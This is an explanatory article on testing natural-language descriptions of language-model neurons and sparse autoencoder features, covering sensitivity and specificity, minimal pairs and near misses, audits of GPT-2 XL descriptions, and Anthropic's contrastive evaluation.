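# Testing the Boundaries of Neurons and Features with Minimal Pairs and Near Misses

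## Features, their descriptions and the two ways a description fails

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those units compute. For a language model, a network that predicts text, they usually describe each unit with a short English phrase, such as "days of the week" or "legal terms". They choose the phrase by collecting the texts that activate the unit most strongly and looking for what those texts have in common. This collection contains no texts that leave the unit inactive, so it gives little information about where the response stops. Boundary testing looks for that limit by changing one element of a text and checking whether the unit switches off, or by searching for texts that fit the description but do not activate the unit.

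### Neurons, sparse autoencoders and activations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, a neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes on the result, called its activation. GPT-2 XL, the OpenAI model used in much of the early work on descriptions, has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each, or 307,200 in all.

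Many neurons are hard to study because they are polysemantic, meaning that several unrelated things activate them. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One potential cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. If so, researchers need to look for these combinations, which are directions in the space of activations. The usual tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE).

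An SAE is a small network with one hidden layer. Researchers train it on the activations of a language model while leaving the model itself unchanged. Its encoder maps the model's activation vector $x$ to a much longer list of feature activations, and its decoder rebuilds $x$ from that list:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the encoder's weights and offset for feature $i$, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, $d_i$ is the feature's direction, and $c$ is a constant. Training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty on the size of the feature activations, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to about 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300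 features were active per token.

The tests in the following sections need only one number per token, which can come from a neuron or an SAE, so "feature" covers both from here on. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) goes further and includes any function that assigns a single number to an input.

### From an activation to on or off

Suppose an SAE has a feature with the description "deadlines". Its activations on the six tokens of "The report is due on Friday" are 0, 0, 0, 2.4, 0.5 and 3.1. To compare this sentence with others, a tester needs one value for each, usually the maximum activation over its tokens, which is 3.1 here. On "The report was read on Friday", the feature's activation is 0 on every token except the last, where it is 0.3, so the sentence's value is 0.3.

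Whether the second sentence counts as activating depends on the threshold. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, count any activation above 0, so both sentences activate the deadline feature. Only the first does at a threshold of 1, which the example uses from now on. Another common rule, which Oikarinen and colleagues formalise, counts an input as activating if its activation is in a chosen top percentage of the dataset. This rule is easy to apply to features whose activations have different scales, but it makes every feature active on the same share of inputs, however rare or common its concept is.

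The choice of activation threshold can change whether a feature seems to fit its description. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature that responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of their training tokens. Of all the tokens that activated the feature, 81% were Arabic. The figure was 25% among the faintest activations and 98% among those above 5. A tester with a threshold of 0 would therefore find a fair number of activations on other text, while a tester with a threshold of 5 would find almost none. Templeton and colleagues found that features in Claude 3 Sonnet also become less specific at low activations. They doubt that very weak activations mean much, but leave open several explanations, including that the model uses activation strength to represent confidence.

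Taking the maximum over tokens also discards information. The model in the Arabic study often splits one Arabic character into two tokens, and the feature typically activates only on the last of them. The feature therefore seems to miss much of the Arabic text when measured on each token, but taking one maximum per sentence hides these gaps. The maximum also favors longer texts, which have more tokens on which the feature might cross the threshold, so the texts being compared should be similar in length.

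### Writing a description and scoring it

Researchers usually display a feature as a list of its top activating examples, with the tokens coloured by activation. Templeton and colleagues take their examples from the 20 texts that activate the feature most, and colour the tokens on a scale from white for no activation to orange for the strongest. For one feature, every excerpt they show mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, so a reader can quickly name the feature.

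No reader can do this for millions of features, so researchers give the examples to a language model. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to every neuron in GPT-2 XL, and *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) retraces the steps. The researchers ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and recorded every neuron's activation at every token. For each neuron, they picked the five excerpts with the highest single activations. They gave GPT-4 the tokens in these excerpts, paired with their activations, and GPT-4 wrote a short description.

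Later pipelines follow the same plan with a different layout and more examples. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, 40 activating examples of 32 tokens for each SAE feature. They marked the activating tokens in the text and listed the activation strengths after it. At their prices, a million descriptions cost about 200 dollars.

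A description is a hypothesis, and there are two standard ways to score it. In the earlier method, simulation, a language model reads the description, without the examples behind it, and predicts the feature's activation at every token of new excerpts. The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and real activations, which is 1 when the two rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relation. Huang and colleagues report that the description of each GPT-2 XL neuron was tested on ten excerpts, five with top activations and five random ones. OpenAI found over 1,000 neurons whose descriptions scored at least 0.8, but acknowledged that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. A description can sound sensible and still score poorly. Among the SAE features in Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues' *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language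 Models* (2023), "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, while a description about the letter W scored 0.55.

Detection is an easier test because the judge need not find the right token. The judge, again a language model relying only on the description, reads whole texts and says which ones activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues reason that SAE features are off almost everywhere, so a description is useful mainly for separating the texts that activate the feature from those that do not. In an earlier version of this work, which the research group EleutherAI published in July 2024, the judge saw 50 activating texts for each feature, five from each tenth of the activation distribution, and 20 random texts that did not activate the feature, in mixed batches of five. The score was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of activating texts that the judge recognised and the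 share of the others that it rejected. Guessing gives 0.5. As an indication of typical scores, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a median detection accuracy of 0.75.

Detection is also cheaper. With Llama 70B as judge, Paulo and colleagues put the cost of scoring 100,000 features at $588, against $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation. The difficulty of the detection test depends heavily on which non-activating texts it includes.

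### Misses and false alarms

Any text either fits the description or does not, and the feature is either on or off. That gives four cells, here with invented sentences for the deadline feature:

| | Feature on | Feature off |
|---|---|---|
| **Text fits "deadlines"** | Correct activation: "The report is due on Friday" | Miss: "Applications close at midnight" |
| **Text does not fit** | False alarm: "The shop is shut on Friday" | Correct silence: "The report was read on Friday" |

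Real descriptions produce both kinds of error. Huang and colleagues examined a GPT-2 XL neuron with the description "days of the week". It activated on a sentence about a music class on Wednesday but not on one about grocery shopping on Thursday, which is a miss. It also activated on a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence, which is a false alarm.

The description does not always settle which row a text belongs in, so somebody has to decide. Huang and colleagues, who write that "the explanations often need their own explanations", discuss the phrase "years between 2000 and 2003". English speakers disagree about whether "between" includes the end points, and the paper chose to include them. On the other reading, activating on "2000" would count as a false alarm, even though the neuron's behaviour would be the same.

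Two ratios summarise the table. Sensitivity is the share of fitting texts on which the feature is on:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{correct activations}}{\text{correct activations} + \text{misses}}$$

Specificity is the share of activating texts that fit:

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\text{correct activations}}{\text{correct activations} + \text{false alarms}}$$

In an example from Oikarinen and colleagues, six pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron activates on the three pets. The description "animal" is too broad. All three activating pictures show animals, so specificity is 1, but only three of the six animals activate the neuron, so sensitivity is 0.5. The description "dog" is too narrow. Both dogs activate the neuron, so sensitivity is 1, but the cat also activates it, which lowers specificity to 0.67. Of the three descriptions,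 only "pet" scores 1 on both sensitivity and specificity.

In the pet example, the neuron is defined to be reliable, so every error comes from the description. We don't know in advance whether a real feature is reliable, so a miss can have two explanations. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) gives the example of a "flower" feature that activates on a description of one kind of flower but not another. The feature may represent something more specific than flowers, in which case a narrower description would fit it exactly, or it may represent flowers but activate on only some of them.

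EleutherAI's example, a feature that activates on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't", belongs to the first kind. The description "the word 'stop'" produces many misses, all of which disappear once the description includes the preceding word. Narrowing the context to "don't" alone would go too far, because every "won't stop" would become a false alarm. The Arabic feature is closer to the second kind. In a random sample of texts, it stayed off on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and another Arabic-script feature was active in exactly those places. It seems more natural to conclude that the two features together represent Arabic script, and that neither covers all of it, than to write the exception into the description.

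A single miss is not enough to tell whether the description is too broad or the feature is unreliable. Several misses can be enough if they share something that the activating examples lack. A narrower description then predicts the misses, and the tester can check it on new texts. Misses with no visible pattern suggest an unreliable feature, though the tester may equally have failed to see the pattern. False alarms are similarly ambiguous, because either the description is too narrow or the feature responds to more than one thing.

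### One ratio, several names

The original papers use the same words for different ratios. Huang and colleagues use "precision" for the share of strings fitting the description that activate the neuron, which is sensitivity as defined above. Their "recall" is specificity. They treat the description as the predictor and the neuron's behaviour as the truth, so a miss is a wrongly predicted activation, and precision is the share of predicted activations that occur. Bricken and colleagues instead treat the feature as a detector and the concept as the thing to detect. Like Huang and colleagues, Paulo and colleagues treat the description as a classifier, but in reporting results they use "sensitivity" for the share of activating texts that the judge recognises, which is nearly the reverse of Anthropic's usage.

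| Share | Name here | Bricken, Templeton | Huang, Oikarinen | Paulo, EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Of the texts that fit, those that activate the feature | Sensitivity | Sensitivity | Precision | Precision |
| Of the texts that activate the feature, those that fit | Specificity | Specificity | Recall | Recall; in Paulo also sensitivity |

Statisticians use "specificity" for yet another quantity, the share of non-fitting texts on which a detector stays off. For a rare concept, this share can be very high even when many of the detector's activations are false alarms. Because Arabic is scarce in the data, a feature could stay off on 99.9% of non-Arabic tokens and still have close to half of its activations on other scripts. Names for the errors vary too. Huang and colleagues call a miss a Type I error and a false alarm a Type II error.

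### Minimal pairs and near misses

"Minimal pair" comes from phonology, the study of sound systems in language. "Sip" and "zip" differ in one sound and mean different things, so *s* and *z* are separate units in English. Linguists in the mid-twentieth century used such substitutions to work out the sounds of languages new to them, changing one element, keeping the rest fixed and checking whether the meaning changed. For a feature, the test is whether the activation changes. "The report is due on Friday" and "The report was read on Friday" have the same subject and weekday, so if the feature is on for the first and off for the second, neither reports nor Fridays can be enough to activate it. The tense also differs, and testing "The report was due on Friday" would show whether that matters.

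The term "near miss" goes back to *Learning Structural Descriptions from Examples*, a thesis by the MIT computer scientist Patrick Winston that also appeared as a chapter in a 1975 book on computer vision. Winston's programs learned concepts from scenes of toy blocks. One example, which he still used in *Lecture 15* of his MIT course, is an arch made of three blocks. A teacher shows the program arches and near misses, which are scenes that just fail to be arches, and the program revises its model of an arch in response. If the two uprights touch and the teacher says that the scene is not an arch, the program can add the requirement of a gap, because the gap is the only thing missing. A scene that differed from an arch in ten ways would teach the program almost nothing, since any of the ten could be the reason it isn't an arch.

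"Near miss" has a slightly different meaning here than in Winston's work. Winston's teacher knew what an arch was and labelled the scenes accordingly. Nobody knows the true concept of a feature, so testers label texts by whether the feature activates. A near miss is a text that resembles the activating examples but leaves the feature off, whether or not it fits the description. "The report was read on Friday" is a near miss for the deadline feature, and also a correct silence because it doesn't fit the description. "The report must be in by Friday" would also be a near miss if the feature stayed off, but it would count as a miss as well because it fits the description. Winston's near misses are closer to hard negatives, which are texts that lack the concept but are easy to confuse with texts that have it. A tester can identify a hard negative by reading it, but has to run the model to identify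 a near miss.

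## What activating examples leave undecided

Several descriptions usually fit all of a feature's activating examples. If the attributes that the examples share always occur together, the examples cannot show which description is correct. Adding random non-activating texts is of limited help, because the texts that would expose a wrong description are often rare.

### Attributes that occur together

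A feature's activating examples might all resemble "Rent is due on Friday", each containing the word "due", a payment and a weekday. The feature could require any one of these attributes, any two, or all three, which makes seven possible requirements. All seven are consistent with every example, so more examples of the same kind would not show which one is correct.

A single edit does better. "Rent is paid on Friday" removes A and keeps B and C, and the seven requirements disagree about it:

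| Possible requirements | Prediction for "Rent is paid on Friday" |
|---|---|
| A; A and B; A and C; A, B and C | Off |
| B; C; B and C | On |

Four possible requirements are left if the feature switches off, and three if it stays on. Removing B alone and then C alone from the original sentence identifies the requirement exactly. In general, $k$ shared attributes allow $2^k - 1$ possible requirements, but $k$ edits are enough to tell them apart. With ten attributes, that is 1,023 requirements and ten edits.

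This count assumes that the feature is a pure conjunction, activating exactly when all the attributes it requires are present. A feature that activates on either "due" or a weekday would stay on after each of the three edits, and none of the seven requirements would fit. The count also assumes that each edit removes one attribute and nothing else, and that the activation never crosses the threshold for an unrelated reason. The tester must also have listed every attribute that matters. If all the examples are in the present tense and nobody noticed, the three edits give no information about tense.

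Random negatives seldom narrow the list, because a non-activating text rules out a requirement only if the text meets it. A text about volcanoes has none of the three attributes, so the feature being off is consistent with all seven requirements. If each attribute appears independently in 1% of texts, about 97% of random texts contain none of them, and a sample of 20, the number in EleutherAI's detection test, has a 55% chance of ruling out nothing. "Rent is paid on Friday" has two of the attributes, so it would rule out three requirements if the feature stayed off, but only about 3 in 10,000 random texts contain two.

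Different attributes occur together in different corpora, so the same unit can attract different descriptions. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT, an early language model from Google. Annotators read the sentences that most strongly activated individual coordinates of the model's activation space. For one coordinate, they gave three confident but incompatible descriptions, one for each corpus. They found patterns in 80% of the top-activating sets for real coordinates, 82% of those for random directions, and 14% of sets of random sentences. One reason Bolukbasi and colleagues give is that sentences close together in activation space tend to resemble each other, so the top sentences for almost any direction will have something in common. A clear theme in the top examples is therefore weak evidence about what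 the unit represents.

Including weaker activating examples does not solve the problem. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based on top examples were concise but failed to cover weaker activations, while descriptions based on examples from the whole range of activations were too broad. A test that uses only top examples would miss both errors.

### Counterexamples that random texts rarely contain

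Huang and colleagues make the argument about rarity with an imaginary neuron. Its description is "2000 and 2001", but it activates only on "2000". If a test contains the two years equally often, the description is wrong half the time. Yet it can easily get a perfect score from OpenAI's simulation test, with its five top and five random excerpts. The top excerpts contain "2000", where the description is right, so the error will normally come to light only if one of the random excerpts contains "2001". If a share $n$ of the corpus does, the probability is

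$$1 - (1 - n)^5 \approx 5n.$$

When $n$ is 0.1%, this probability is about 0.5%, or one test in 200. Twenty random texts would raise it to 2%. Paulo and colleagues use 100 non-activating texts per feature, which would raise it to just under 10% if all of them were random. Reaching 95% would take about 3,000 random texts.

Even if a test includes "2001", the error may barely lower the score. If a judge wrongly expects activation on one of 100 non-activating texts and makes no other mistake, balanced accuracy falls from 1 to 0.995. A researcher comparing average scores would not notice the drop. Huang and colleagues instead generate test texts from the description, so about half contain "2001". Five such texts have a 97% chance of exposing the error.

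SAE features can have exceptions similar to that of a neuron that activates on "2000" but not "2001". *DECODE* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) discusses feature absorption, in which a feature seems to track a concept but has arbitrary exceptions, on which another feature activates instead. The Arabic-script feature that stayed off on the prefix "al-" looks like an example. *DECODE* extends the idea to any arbitrary division of one concept between two features. Each feature looks coherent on its own, so scoring features one at a time does not reveal the division.

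OpenAI's team found a GPT-2 neuron that, like EleutherAI's feature, activates on "stop" only after words such as "don't". *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that a description covering every "stop" still got a high score. Few random excerpts contain "stop", so they seldom test whether the preceding word matters. OpenAI's original paper credits the researcher who discovered this neuron with first noticing that the descriptions were too broad.

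### An audit of 300 high-scoring descriptions

To measure how often such errors occur, Huang and colleagues then sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8 in OpenAI's test, about the top 0.6% of all neurons in the model. OpenAI took a score of 0.8 to mean only that the description accounts for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior". Huang and colleagues tested the stricter claim that the neuron activates on all the texts that fit the description and on no others.

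To look for misses, the researchers had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, list 20 words or phrases that fit each description and write a sentence containing each one. For the description "words expressing appreciation, importance, or overlooking", the list included "grateful" and "forgive", and one sentence was about being grateful for support and love. The researchers counted a miss when the neuron did not activate on the listed word or phrase.

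To look for false alarms, they searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron, recorded the surrounding sentences and asked GPT-3.5 which strings fit the description. Given the description "color-related words" and a list that included "green", "phoenix", "brown" and "hawaii", GPT-3.5 kept the colours and left out "phoenix" and "hawaii".

The researchers checked the sentences by hand and found more than 95% of them valid. Most of the mistakes involved descriptions of spelling, because GPT-3.5 processes tokens rather than individual letters. For these descriptions, the researchers used a short program to determine which strings fit. They dropped sentences that were wrong or ambiguous.

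The average sensitivity was 0.64 and the average specificity was 0.50, so neurons failed to activate on about a third of the texts that fit their descriptions, and half of their activations were on texts that didn't fit. The average F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two ratios, was 0.56. Random pairings of neurons and descriptions scored 0, so the descriptions carried information. Descriptions of the form of words, such as spelling, had a sensitivity of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest.

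The errors were often systematic. The "days of the week" neuron failed to activate on some weekdays without "on" before them, and it activated consistently on names such as "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on". The top examples presumably contained many phrases like "on Monday", but the description mentioned only the weekday. "On" does not seem strictly required, though, because the neuron activated on the sentence about a music class "every Wednesday evening".

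Another neuron had the description "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". The researchers wrote minimal pairs by replacing each adjective with its opposite, such as changing "negligible" to "drastic" in "The pandemic had a negligible impact on the economy". The activations had a similar distribution on both sets of sentences, so the neuron apparently responds to the size of a change, whether large or small. When the team inspected 100 descriptions with false alarms by hand, at least six involved opposites, including a neuron with a description about "below" that activated on "above". In most of the other cases, the neuron activated on texts that were unrelated to the description but shared a different theme, which suggests that these neurons are polysemantic.

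Huang and colleagues also combined neurons with similar descriptions, using a fitted weighted sum of their activations to predict whether a text fits the description. With one neuron, F1 was 0.60, compared with 0.29 for a random neuron. With 16 neurons it rose to 0.73, but 16 random neurons reached 0.69, so most of the benefit came from using more neurons rather than from choosing them by description. In separate interventions, Huang and colleagues tested whether the neurons affect the model's output.

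The correlation between F1 and OpenAI's score was −0.1. Every neuron in the sample had scored at least 0.8, and a correlation over such a narrow range would probably be weak even if the score worked well over the full range. The result therefore suggests only that, among descriptions that all score well, higher scores did not go with greater accuracy.

The audit's activation threshold of 0 may also make the figures look worse. As with the Arabic feature, a stricter threshold would probably raise specificity, though it could also add misses. The 2023 audit tested descriptions by GPT-4 of individual neurons in a 2019 model, so its exact error rates should not be applied to current SAE features. However, later pipelines share some of the scoring method's weaknesses.

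### What the scores reward

Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether common scores can detect a description that is too broad. They took the correct labels for a neuron's concept and added the same number of wrong ones at random, which halves sensitivity and should lower a useful score. They ran the test on neurons from vision and language models, and counted a score as lower only if it dropped by at least 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Correlation fell for 99.9% of neurons when the inputs were a uniform sample, but for only 60% when half the inputs were top-activating and half random, as in OpenAI's test. They say this result explains why the audit found low F1 scores among highly rated descriptions.

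Balanced accuracy, the usual score for detection, did no better. It decreased for 54% of neurons, again because the concepts are rare. Suppose that a concept appears in 0.1% of texts and a description covers those texts plus an equal number of others. The description is wrong about half of the texts it covers, but it excludes 99.9% of the non-activating ones, so balanced accuracy drops by only 0.0005.

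A test with top and random excerpts can even score a method that ignores the description above one that uses it. OpenAI's files list the top excerpts first. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, used a rule that predicts activity on the first five excerpts and none on the rest. On 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, this rule scored 0.227, while GPT-4's simulations, which used the descriptions, scored 0.160. Chen chose the rule after seeing the data. A score of 0.8 is well above the rule's average, but low and middling scores may reflect little more than the difference between top and random excerpts.

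The choice of negatives still matters on newer models. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, had one language model write descriptions of SAE features and another judge which texts activate them. Each feature had up to 50 activating texts and 50 random inactive ones. A harder version of the test replaced the random texts with inactive texts on which a similar feature was active. The score was the AUROC, the probability that the judge ranks an activating text above an inactive one, so guessing gives 0.5. These are the results for random samples of 100 features, with Qwen2.5-32B writing the descriptions and a Mistral model judging:

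| Model | Random inactive texts | Similar inactive texts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.677 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.819 | 0.675 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.833 | 0.675 |

The descriptions seem to work better for Llama and Gemma features than for GPT-2 features when tested with random texts, but this advantage disappears with similar texts. Scores fell in all eight models Delisle and Tan tested, and again in every model when the two language models exchanged roles. Some of the similar texts may fit the description, in which case the judge applied it correctly and the feature failed to activate. Either way, the description does not separate these texts from the activating ones.

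Overly broad descriptions therefore remain a problem for SAEs, as *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) also reports. A description can also score well even though the feature responds to many inputs outside the described concept. *FADE* (2025) gives an example that scored 0.77 in an evaluation by the research group Transluce.

### Wording that leaves membership open

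A critic could object that some of the audit's errors come from how the testers read the descriptions. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contain the phrase "related to". One covers "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could mean Italian food, pizza ingredients or both. Others name a general category and then narrow it, as in "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". If the neuron stays off on a question mark, that counts as an error only if the description is read broadly. With enough such cases, the error rate would depend as much on how GPT-3.5 interprets the descriptions as on the neuron.

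Huang and colleagues raise this problem themselves. They excluded ambiguous sentences from their audit, so the reported errors should mostly be clear ones. For example, a neuron described as activating on days of the week missed Thursday, and one described as activating on colours missed magenta. But excluding ambiguous texts tends to remove cases near the edge of a concept, where the tester most wants to know what the feature does.

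More broadly, Huang and colleagues attribute the vagueness to natural language itself. Two people can settle what "specifically periods" means by talking, but a researcher with a list of machine-written descriptions cannot. Researchers could restrict descriptions to a less ambiguous subset of English, but Huang and colleagues argue that readers would then need special training, so an existing formalism such as a programming language might work better.

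Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) built a language of this kind in *Semantic Regexes*. It has separate markers for an exact string, the forms of a word and a category of meaning. These markers can be combined in sequence or limited to a context. For a feature that activates on times followed by "p.m.", the description is a time category followed by the exact string "p.m.". The English description referred to hours "in the 'p.m.' format", which one reader took to mean any time in the evening.

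To test whether the new language helps readers, Boggust and colleagues gave 24 AI experts descriptions of 12 GPT-2 features. For each description, the participants wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one similar phrase that should not. The researchers measured the gap between the highest activation on the three phrases and the activation on the fourth. Structured descriptions did at least as well as English ones on 9 of the 12 features. The participants needed only a short introduction and one example. Boggust and colleagues take this as evidence against the worry that readers would need special training, but all the participants were experts from the researchers' own institution.

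Some ambiguity remains. The language does not specify whether "fruit" also covers "Fruit". A description with the category "musician" wrongly suggested that "guitarist" would strongly activate a feature for famous musicians such as Taylor Swift. In automatic tests, the structured descriptions were about as accurate as English ones. They also came from a feature's top ten activating examples. If every weekday in those examples follows "on", a description that requires the preposition and one that omits it both fit all ten and are equally precise.

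## Building minimal pairs that switch a feature on or off

A minimal pair can show which part of an activating text a feature depends on. The order of steps matters when building one, because almost any edit changes the activation slightly and it is easy to invent an explanation after seeing the result.

### From a hypothesis to a comparison

The tester starts with a hypothesis that an edit could contradict. "Deadlines" is too vague, but "the feature activates when a text gives the day by which somebody must do something" is specific enough to test. The feature should switch off if an edit removes the obligation but keeps the day, and it should stay on if the edit only changes the task.

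Next, the tester identifies the element to change, which is often not the token with the highest activation. In "The report is due on Friday", the activation peaks at "Friday", but the same word barely activates the feature in "The report was read on Friday". The tester therefore changes "due", two tokens earlier.

The tester then edits in both directions. Removing the element from an activating text tests whether it is necessary there, and adding it to a silent text tests whether it is sufficient there. If a feature requires both "due" and a weekday, for example, removing "due" switches it off, but adding "due" to a text without a weekday does nothing. Testers also usually begin with texts they chose for their high activations, and most changes to an extreme example make it less extreme. Adding the element to silent texts avoids this bias.

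Each pair also needs a control edit, a change of similar size elsewhere in the same text. If swapping "report" for "budget" lowers the activation as much as removing "due", the feature may just be sensitive to the exact wording. A one-word control is too weak for an edit that adds a whole clause. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the active SAE features on original and altered prompts, and finds that adding context or wrapping the prompt in extra text changed the set of active features more than two small local edits did. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, recommends similar controls, including null edits and changes of matched size, for experiments that alter a feature's activation directly.

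Before running the model, somebody should read each pair to check that both sentences sound natural, that the edited one lacks the element being tested, and that nothing else important has changed. Doing this first prevents the tester from discarding only the pairs that contradict the hypothesis.

The last step is to compare activations at matching tokens. Most current language models process text from left to right, so the activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. Tokens before the edit should therefore have the same activations in both versions, which is a useful check on the code. The effect can appear only at the edited token or later, and the cleanest place to measure it is a later word that both versions share, such as "Friday". If $a$ is the activation at that word, the drop beyond what the control edit causes is

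$$(a_{\text{original}} - a_{\text{edited}}) - (a_{\text{original}} - a_{\text{control}}) = a_{\text{control}} - a_{\text{edited}}.$$

The original cancels out, so the comparison that matters is between the edited text and the control text.

### Six pairs for the deadline feature

These pairs use invented activations and the threshold of 1. Each number is the maximum over the text.

| Edit | Original | Edited | Activation |
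|---|---|---|---|
| Remove "due" | The report is due on Friday | The report is out on Friday | 3.1 → 0.2 |
| Add "due" | The forms are ready on Friday | The forms are due on Friday | 0.1 → 2.8 |
| Control | The report is due on Friday | The budget is due on Friday | 3.1 → 2.9 |
| Change the tense | The report is due on Friday | The report was due on Friday | 3.1 → 1.4 |
| Remove the weekday | The report is due on Friday | The report is due at midnight | 3.1 → 2.4 |
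| Reverse "shut" | The shop is shut on Friday | The shop is open on Friday | 1.8 → 0.2 |

Removing "due" switches the feature off, and adding it switches the feature on. The control edit lowers the activation by only 0.2. Removing "due" lowers the activation by 2.7 relative to the control text, which is far more than a change of noun can explain.

The tense edit lowers the activation by 1.7 but leaves the feature on. A tester who records only "on" or "off" would report no effect, while one with a threshold of 1.5 would report a flip. The drop is much larger than the control's, so the tense probably matters. The feature responds less either to the past tense or to deadlines that have passed. A past-tense sentence with the deadline still ahead, such as "He said it was due next Friday", would help separate these explanations.

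Replacing "on Friday" with "at midnight" also lowers the maximum activation only partly, to 2.4, but that maximum comes from "due", where the activation cannot change because the text up to that word is the same. The maximum can therefore hide a larger drop at the final word. If the activation there falls from 3.1 to 0.7, then "due" activates the feature by itself, and a weekday after it activates the feature again, while "midnight" does not.

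The shop sentence was a false alarm for the description "deadlines". Changing "shut" to "open" switches the feature off, so the weekday alone did not cause the false alarm. The feature may respond to days when something ends, as well as to deadlines. "Applications close at midnight" was a miss, but changing "at midnight" to "on Friday" should switch the feature on if it needs a weekday whenever "due" is absent.

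If removing the element changes nothing, the feature may not need it, or the text may contain a second cue. For example, removing "due" from "The deadline is near and the report is due on Friday" might leave the feature on because "deadline" is still there. The tester should repeat the edit on a text where the element is the only cue before dropping the hypothesis.

One sentence is not enough to draw a conclusion about an edit, so the tester should repeat each edit with different topics and wordings. The tester can divide each change by the feature's standard deviation to compare changes across features with different scales. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) does this for a driving model after editing only the camera image. Turning a green light red caused large shifts in a small set of SAE features and changed the model's planned path from driving on to stopping.

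### Templates, hand edits and model-written edits

A template is a fixed sentence with a slot. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used one to test directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions such as fear and calm. The user's message was "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", and the researchers varied X from a safe dose to a dangerous one. They measured activation at the colon after "Assistant", just before the model's reply, so that they measured the same token each time. According to Anthropic's summary, activation increased along the "afraid" direction and decreased along the "calm" direction as the dose rose.

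No single word in the prompt expresses fear, so the result is evidence that the direction tracks the meaning of the situation. Varying the number in the slot also shows how the response grows, which a single pair cannot show. The number is a possible confound, though, because a direction could respond to any large quantity. A second template in which a larger number is harmless or welcome would be a good control.

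Templates are easy to use and keep the wording constant, but the results may hold only for the chosen sentence. Hand edits allow more variety and let the writer preserve the intended meaning, as when Huang and colleagues replaced adjectives with their opposites, but they are slow to produce in large numbers. Language models can write thousands of varied pairs, though they sometimes change too much or leave the concept in the sentence that should lack it. Researchers can combine the methods by writing a few example pairs, extending the set with a language model, and having people check the results.

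### Anthropic's contrastive evaluation

Anthropic's contrastive evaluation from August 2024 uses model-written pairs to test whether a feature's activating examples help predict its response to new text. The researchers had noticed that a feature often activated on one text but not another, even though their interpretation of the feature applied equally to both. The evaluation measures how serious this problem is.

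The method starts with a list of about a hundred concepts. Some are concrete, such as apples, chairs and anthrax. Others are ideas or situations, such as survivorship bias, gentrification, and pretending to like food. The list also covers grammar and code, with entries such as a sentence with a transitive verb or imbalanced parentheses. For each concept, a language model is prompted to write two sentences. The first should involve the concept. The second should not, but should otherwise be as similar as possible in content, wording and structure, and every other concept in one sentence should also appear in the other.

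The researchers run both sentences through the model and look at features that activate on only one of them. For each such feature, a judge sees text fragments that activated it, along with the most active tokens and their activations. The judge then reads the two new sentences and must choose the one that activates the feature, guessing if it is unsure. Chance accuracy is therefore 50%, as long as the activating sentence is equally likely to come first or second. In the experiments Anthropic reports, the judge was Claude 3 Haiku.

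Anthropic's example of a "flower" feature shows how the score can fall. Suppose the concept is pastel colours, and the feature activates on a sentence about a pale pink tulip but not on one about a bright red tulip. If the feature's known examples are all flowers with no pattern of colour, they fit both sentences equally well, and the judge can only guess. If the examples are mostly pale flowers, the judge has a good reason to choose the pink tulip. A score near 50% therefore means that the examples do not show why the feature activates on one sentence and not the other. The feature may be erratic, or the examples may be too few to show a real pattern, and the score cannot distinguish between these explanations.

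Anthropic calculates the accuracy in two ways. The first is the share of correct answers. The second weights each answer by the feature's activation on the sentence, divided by the feature's maximum in the SAE's training data. If the judge is right about a sentence at 80% of the maximum and wrong about one at 10%, the unweighted accuracy is 50% and the weighted accuracy is 0.8 / 0.9, or 89%. The weighted accuracy therefore depends more on strong activations, where features tend to be more specific.

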